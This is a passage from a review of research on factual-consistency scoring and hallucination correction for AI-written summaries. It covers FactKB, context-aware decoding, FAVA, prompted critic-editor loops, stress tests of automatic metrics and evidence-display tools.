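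The paper reports no control with scrambled facts, which could separate these explanations. This control would shuffle the entities in the practice text, so that Hillary Clinton might be born in Oslo and Chicago might be the capital of France, and leave everything else the same. If the score stayed near 89, the truth of the facts would not matter, whereas a fall towards plain RoBERTa's score would show that it did. The paper also gives no results for a version trained on UMLS and tested on the three scientific sets, where medical facts ought to help most.

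The 13-point gain may be inflated, because the plain RoBERTa score looks low. FactCC+, an older classifier, reached 83.9 on the same test. Plain RoBERTa matched FactGraph overall on FRANK but trailed it by more than 11 points on FactCollect. On the scientific sets, where RoBERTa was often as good as the other rivals, practice on facts added only 5 or 6 points.

Knowing facts about the world could even be a disadvantage, because the model might accept a detail that is true but missing from the article, such as the correct year of an election. The second stage of training should discourage this, but the paper does not test whether it does.

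### Limits, and a test on tables

FactKB gives one score for the whole summary and doesn't show where the error is, whereas DAE does, because it scores individual grammatical links. FactKB's score could therefore be used to choose which summaries a corrector such as FactEdit should edit, but not which words to change. Feng and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a simpler and more accurate score. FactKB needs a single step, while DAE has to parse the grammar first and FactGraph has to build its graphs.

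They also acknowledge that the two stages of training make the settings hard to tune, that they tested only one new field, science, and that the model may pick up biases from RoBERTa or the knowledge base. FactKB is also limited to English, the language RoBERTa was trained on.

Haussmann (2025), in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation*, tested FactKB on short descriptions of data tables, which people had judged for whether they matched the tables. Haussmann converted the tables to plain text and gave them to FactKB in place of articles. FactKB's correlation with the human judgements was 0.22, the highest of the general-purpose scores tried, but this accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the judgements. CHRF, which measures overlap with a reference text, reached 0.16, and BERTScore reached 0.12. A score trained specifically for this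 task reached 0.59.

### FactKB as a measure in later research

Researchers have mostly used FactKB to test whether new ways of generating text reduce hallucination. An early and influential case is context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*. Tsvetkov co-authored both the CAD and FactKB papers. CAD has a language model score each possible next word twice, once with the article and once without it. It then multiplies the first score by (1 + α) and subtracts α times the second, which favours words that the article makes more likely. For summaries, α was 0.5.

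Shi and colleagues tested eight models on two news datasets, and CAD raised every model's FactKB score on both. The average gain was about 7 points on CNN/Daily Mail and 13 on XSum. The only other measure of factual consistency for these summaries was a version of BERTScore, so the evidence that CAD makes summaries more faithful depends heavily on FactKB.

CAD had a much smaller advantage when measured with AlignScore, another classifier that compares a text with its source. In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found that CAD beat ordinary decoding by only about 2 points on average. The comparison isn't exact, because they used newer models and a stronger form of ordinary decoding.

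Other studies followed CAD in using FactKB, sometimes on material it suits poorly. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) reports better FactKB scores for summaries that answer a question, but no matching gain in ROUGE. One of its two datasets, PubMedQA, is biomedical, and FactKB had done only moderately better than guessing on biomedical claims. Huang, Zhang and colleagues used FactKB only on news, with 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles, in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025).

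Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) applied FactKB to question answering in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*. In their NQ-Swap test, each document contains a wrong name in place of the true answer, and a faithful model should answer with the name in the document. With Llama2-13B, AdaCAD answered 74% of questions correctly but had a FactKB score of only 35. One version of Zhang and colleagues' own method had a FactKB score of 55 but answered just 26% correctly. The two measures agreed better for Mistral-7B. Accuracy on this test directly measures faithfulness to the document, so FactKB is not a safe substitute for it. The disagreement may arise because the short answers are unlike summaries, or because the faithful answers are false in the real world.

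On ordinary news summaries, the more common problem is now that almost everything gets a high score. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, scored CNN/Daily Mail summaries with five classifiers, including the newer MiniCheck and FaithLens:

| | FactKB | FaithLens | AlignScore | MiniCheck | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
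| BART | 98.5 | 98.0 | 91.6 | 95.0 | 75.9 |
| BART with FactEdit | 98.7 | 97.9 | 91.5 | 94.8 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.5 | 99.1 | 75.1 | 76.0 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.1 | 98.7 | 65.2 | 56.8 | 40.2 |

FactKB and FaithLens score all of these systems at about 98 or 99, while the other three classifiers score BART very differently from the two newer models. We can't tell which group is right without human ratings of the same summaries. The newer models reword more, and some classifiers may wrongly lower their scores for it. But FactKB probably does miss errors here. On the CNN/Daily Mail part of FactCollect, about 88% of its labels were correct, but its balanced accuracy was only 77%. This happens when a classifier does worse on the rarer label, which on CNN/Daily Mail is "unfaithful".

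Wang, Wang and Xu's own method builds a summary by choosing sentences from several drafts. When 20 people compared 100 pairs of summaries, half from BART and half from Llama-3-8B, they rated the new summaries 4.47 out of 5 for consistency, against 4.03 for the others. For Llama-3-8B, the MiniCheck score rose by almost 12 points, but the FactKB score only rose from 98.51 to 98.55. FactKB can still identify weak systems, and it gave some older summarizers about 80 in the same study. But newer models already score so high on CNN/Daily Mail that FactKB can show very little improvement.

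## FAVA and large language models as editors and judges

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), with Balachandran as third author, introduced FAVA in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*. FAVA finds each error, labels its type and suggests a correction in one pass. Of the earlier systems, FactEdit has no separate step for finding errors, and FactKB doesn't show where they are.

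FAVA checks chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. Because these questions don't come with a source document, a search program picks five passages from Wikipedia, and a language model compares the answer with them. A hallucination here is a statement that contradicts what is known about the world or that the evidence can't confirm, so the standard is closer to truth than to faithfulness to a source.

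### Six types of error

Most of these examples about the footballer Lionel Messi come from the paper, slightly reworded:

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | One name, date or number | Messi was born on 12 June 1987. (It was 24 June.) |
| Relation | A verb or other linking word | Messi acquired the club PSG. |
| Contradictory sentence | The whole statement | Messi was never captain of Argentina. |
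| Invented | It concerns something that doesn't exist | Messi is famous for his airplane kick. |
| Subjective | It is an opinion | Messi is the best player in the world. |
| Unverifiable | No evidence for or against it | Messi likes singing to his family. |

Entity and relation errors can usually be fixed by changing a word or phrase, while fixing the other types often means deleting text. The last two types are errors only in a loose sense, since an opinion isn't a false statement and an unverifiable claim may be true. Together they made up about a fifth of the errors annotators marked in ChatGPT's answers.

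### Training on errors made to order

Mishra and colleagues cite FactEdit as one inspiration for their training data. FactEdit took its errors from a small model's lower-ranked guesses, but by 2024 researchers could simply ask GPT-4 or ChatGPT for a particular type of error. A typical training example took four steps:

1. ChatGPT rewrote a Wikipedia passage in another style, such as a blog article or a tweet.
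2. ChatGPT or GPT-4 inserted errors, one type at a time, and marked each change. GPT-4 wrote the invented and unverifiable claims.
3. A program reversed the marks. The passage with errors became the input, and the same passage with each error labelled and corrected became the output for the editor to learn.
4. The program added the original Wikipedia passage and four related paragraphs in random order, so that the editor had to find the relevant evidence.

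The researchers made 35,074 examples this way, about 5,000 of them from question-and-answer pairs, and spent about $3,000 on the two models. They then trained Llama2-Chat 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, as the editor. The six types of synthetic error are about equally common in FAVA's training examples, whereas entity errors alone made up nearly half of the errors in real answers.

### How well FAVA worked

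To build the FavaBench benchmark, 20 students marked the errors in answers that ChatGPT and two Llama2-Chat models gave to 200 questions. Between 60% and 70% of each model's answers had at least one error. Two students checked each answer. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a sentence had an error, but only 60% of the time on the exact type of error, so even a very good system would not score close to 100.

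Mishra and colleagues tested FAVA on 902 annotated passages from this benchmark. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that the system flags. These are the average F1 scores for finding the right type of error in each sentence:

| System | ChatGPT's answers | Llama2-Chat 70B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18.8 | 24.1 |
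| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 24.4 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4 without passages | 34.2 | 42.5 |
| FAVA | 48.1 | 47.2 |

FAVA scored highest, but the comparison with GPT-4 is uneven because FAVA could read Wikipedia passages and GPT-4 could not. The researchers found it too expensive to give GPT-4 the passages. The passages raised ChatGPT's score by about 4 to 6 points, and FAVA led GPT-4 by less than 5 points on the Llama2 answers.

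The paper's averages are also higher than its own formula gives, which is a plain mean over the six types. Applied to the printed scores for each type, that formula gives 44.8 and 41.1 for FAVA and 27.1 and 29.9 for GPT-4. FAVA's lead is larger with these means than with the printed averages.

Mishra and colleagues single out invented and unverifiable claims as weak points. FAVA's F1 on invented claims was 16.7 in ChatGPT's answers and 52.2 in Llama2's. On unverifiable claims, it was 35.3 for ChatGPT and 43.4 for Llama2. Five passages are often enough to correct a birth date, but showing that something doesn't exist takes a much wider search.

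To test the corrections, the researchers had FAVA edit biographies written by three models. They scored the results with FActScore, which splits a text into small facts and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. FAVA raised the score by 3.3 points for ChatGPT, 4.4 for Alpaca 7B and 9.3 for Alpaca 13B. When ChatGPT edited its own biographies, the score fell by 8.1 points without Wikipedia passages and 4.0 with them. Some of FAVA's gains may come from deleting doubtful statements instead of correcting them, since either raises the share of supported facts.

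The gains also depended heavily on the search. FAVA raised Alpaca 13B's score by only 1.7 points with a single passage and 4.5 with five. The full 9.3-point gain required better ranking of the passages and one passage chosen by the name of the person in the biography.

These results are from early 2024, and general models have improved greatly since. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) trained Phi-4, a newer model with 14 billion parameters, on FAVA's data and compared it with OpenAI's o3. Phi-4 was better at finding errors, with an overall F1 of 79.8 against o3's 69.8, but o3 was better at correcting them. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, o3's edits scored 92.6, compared with 85.1 for Phi-4's and 34.4 for the unedited text.

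Tan and colleagues describe this dataset as synthetic, so the test probably favoured Phi-4, which had trained on errors of the same kind. Phi-4's F1 was above 90 on both invented and unverifiable claims, which were hard for FAVA in real answers. The paper also treats o3 and GPT-4o as two names for one model, so it is unclear which OpenAI model was tested.

### A critic and an editor without special training

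Instead of training a model, Lee and colleagues prompted a general one to act first as a critic and then as an editor. The critic reads the article and the summary and scores the summary from 1 to 5. If the score is below 5, the same model edits the summary in a fresh session, usually after naming the faulty words, the type of error or both. The critic then scores the new version, and this repeats until the critic gives a 5 or the editor has made five attempts.

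The best critic on FRANK was Llama 3.3 70B, whose scores had a Pearson correlation with human judgement of 0.66 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.47 on XSum. These are higher than FactKB's 0.57 and 0.29 to 0.35, but the two papers may calculate correlation differently. FactCC's correlation on CNN/Daily Mail, for example, is 0.49 in this study and 0.36 in the original FRANK paper. DAE was still better than Llama at separating faithful from unfaithful summaries on XSum, with a balanced accuracy of 84% against at most 79%.

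Lee and colleagues report an "editing success rate" of 98.6% for Llama on FRANK. This sounds impressive, but it's the share of unfaithful summaries that the editor changed in any way, right or wrong. The actual scores give a mixed picture:

| FRANK summaries | QAFactEval | DAE | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.43 | 0.795 | 0.374 |
| CompEdit | 2.68 | 0.786 | 0.370 |
| Mixtral 8x7B as critic and editor | 3.50 | 0.941 | 0.403 |
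| Llama 3.3 70B as critic and editor | 3.64 | 0.803 | 0.392 |

QAFactEval generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. Both models improved this score a lot, but only Mixtral did the same for DAE. The study did not include FactEdit, so it can't show whether prompting works better than FactEdit. The trained editors in the comparison were CompEdit and, on a second dataset, one trained on human corrections.

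The human evaluation is more informative. With GPT-4 as critic and editor, judges found 203 of 292 edited summaries (70%) consistent with the article. The share was about the same for XSum, where only 8% of FRANK's original summaries were faithful. Unless the sample was unusually easy, the loop corrected many summaries that were initially wrong, though three in ten still had errors.

Extra rounds can also make a summary worse. In one example, the original summary said that Russia's lower house had approved a bill on new passports for Russian citizens. Mixtral's first edit added a mention of Ukrainians facing a "brown threat", and by the third round the summary was entirely about Russian passports for Ukrainians. The critic then accepted it as faithful, although it was still wrong. A model can miss mistakes when it judges its own writing.

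### Stress tests of the automatic scores

Much of the evidence for these correctors comes from automatic scores, and several studies have looked for ways to manipulate those scores. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to the end of summaries. Scores from SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck rose by about 0.1 to 0.15 on average, roughly as much as they did when people corrected real errors. In one extreme case, an empty sentence raised the AlignScore of a claim about the PlayStation 4 from 0.33 to 0.76.

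The empty phrases barely affected GPT-4o-mini when it was prompted to act as a judge, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the document. When the researchers gave it documents that contradicted well-known facts, it preferred the unsupported summary to the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary documents. FactKB might have the same weakness, but Ramprasad and Wallace did not test it, FactCC or DAE.

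Godbole and Jia (2025) did test FactKB, though only in an appendix to *Verify with Caution*. They left out FactCC and DAE. Each test asks whether a document supports a claim, which is usually one sentence. Here are some of the balanced accuracies:

| Test set | GPT-4-turbo | AlignScore | FactKB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, older summarizers | 63.3 | 52.6 | 58.5 |
| XSum, older summarizers | 75.5 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
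| CNN/Daily Mail, chat models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 80.0 | 75.9 | 50.4 |
| Average of all 14 test sets | 76.9 | 70.5 | 56.9 |

FactKB had the lowest average of the systems tested, not far above guessing. It accepted 64.8% of unsupported claims on average, and 96.3% of those in the chat models' CNN/Daily Mail summaries. This is strong evidence that newer models' summaries on that dataset contain real errors despite their near-perfect FactKB scores.

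On XSum, FactKB made the opposite mistake, rejecting 54% of the supported summaries. Its scores may depend partly on style, since telling the two datasets apart was useful in its training. FactKB was trained on whole news summaries, though, and many of these tests use single sentences or other kinds of text.

The five newer judges in the main study had problems too. They tended to reject supported claims that reworded the source heavily, and they often missed small errors in text that was mostly copied. This could partly explain why MiniCheck gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B such low scores.

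Two judges with about the same accuracy can also give very different error rates. On one set of dialogue summaries, people found errors in 18.6% of the best system's sentences. The lowest error rate was 6.3% with GPT-4-turbo as the judge and 29.7% with a version of MiniCheck, though both judges had a balanced accuracy of about 69%. Godbole and Jia therefore advise researchers to check a score against human labels before using it on a new kind of text.

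Long documents add further difficulties. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) examined six scores, again without FactKB, FactCC or DAE. GPT-4o rewrote summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers in seven ways that should have preserved the meaning. All six scores changed. UniEval did badly whenever the rewrite used a negative, such as "did not fail" for "succeeded", and AlignScore dropped sharply when the legal summaries were rewritten in several of these ways.

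Scores for the stories and judgments were also lower when claims were broad and drew on many parts of the document. But the study had no human ratings, so some of those low scores may have been correct.

### Training on cases where weak scores agree

One response to unreliable scores is to use several and keep only the cases where they agree. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) do this in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. They have a model write two similar summaries of the same text, then score both with SummaC and with SBERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. They discard the pair if the two metrics don't give the same summary the higher score, which removed about 27% to 37% of pairs. They then train the model to prefer the higher-scoring summary in each remaining pair.

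This helped an old model far more than newer ones. On XSum, BART's AlignScore rose from 61.9 to 86.6 and its FactCC score from 65.7 to 83.3. For Llama 3.2, AlignScore rose only from 86.1 to 88.7, and for a small DeepSeek model from 82.5 to 83.2. Ye and colleagues used FactCC only to test the results and did not use FactKB or DAE.

Agreement between the two scores can't remove a bias they share, such as favoring wording close to the source. In Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, SummaC also failed to give corrected summaries higher scores. Some of the improvement may come from saying less. Ye and colleagues found that summaries produced after this training left out more details, and ChatGPT usually chose the earlier summaries when comparing overall quality.

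### Showing the evidence to the reader

In *FACTS&EVIDENCE*, Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) present a tool that lets readers inspect the evidence for themselves. A language model splits a text into single claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. The tool then searches the web and picks out relevant passages, and the model judges whether each passage supports the claim and explains why.

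A sentence's credibility score is the fraction of the pieces of evidence that support it. The tool colours sentences red below 0.3, orange from 0.3 to 0.6 and green from 0.6 upwards. Readers can open each claim to see the evidence. They can also exclude a page or a whole type of source, such as blogs and social media when checking medical advice, and the score then updates.

The formula gives every source the same weight, so a careless blog counts as much as a scientific article unless the reader removes it. A false claim could also look credible if several websites repeat it.

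On FavaBench, the tool reached an F1 of 84 for ChatGPT's answers and 87 for Llama2-Chat's when deciding whether a sentence had an error. Boonsanong and colleagues report a lead of about 40 points over prompted ChatGPT and GPT-4, but they did not include FAVA. FAVA scored about 80 on a similar test in its own paper, but similar prompted models scored much higher there than in Boonsanong and colleagues' comparison, so the two sets of results are probably not comparable.

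The researchers traced 30 of the tool's wrong answers to their causes. In 53% of them, the search had failed to find or read suitable pages. Another 27% came from badly worded claims, and 20% from a wrong judgement of the evidence. FAVA also had more trouble finding the right evidence than interpreting it.

### Errors in 2026

Recent language models still misstate what they summarize. *Faithful by Design* (2026) examines summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries by hand from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average for factual accuracy was 2.29, with broadly similar results across the three models, and numerical results were often imprecise or wrong. The sample is small, only one person rated it, and none of the models was the newest by late 2026. The scores also can't be compared directly with FRANK's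 error rates, but they show that the problem remains in a field where a wrong number could matter a great deal.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human and model summaries on five datasets, using four automatic scores that check claims against outside knowledge. Human summaries scored higher by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. Earlier studies that checked summaries only against the source had sometimes favoured the models. The paper's explanation is that people more often add true background information on purpose, while models more often make things up, and a check against the source alone penalizes both.
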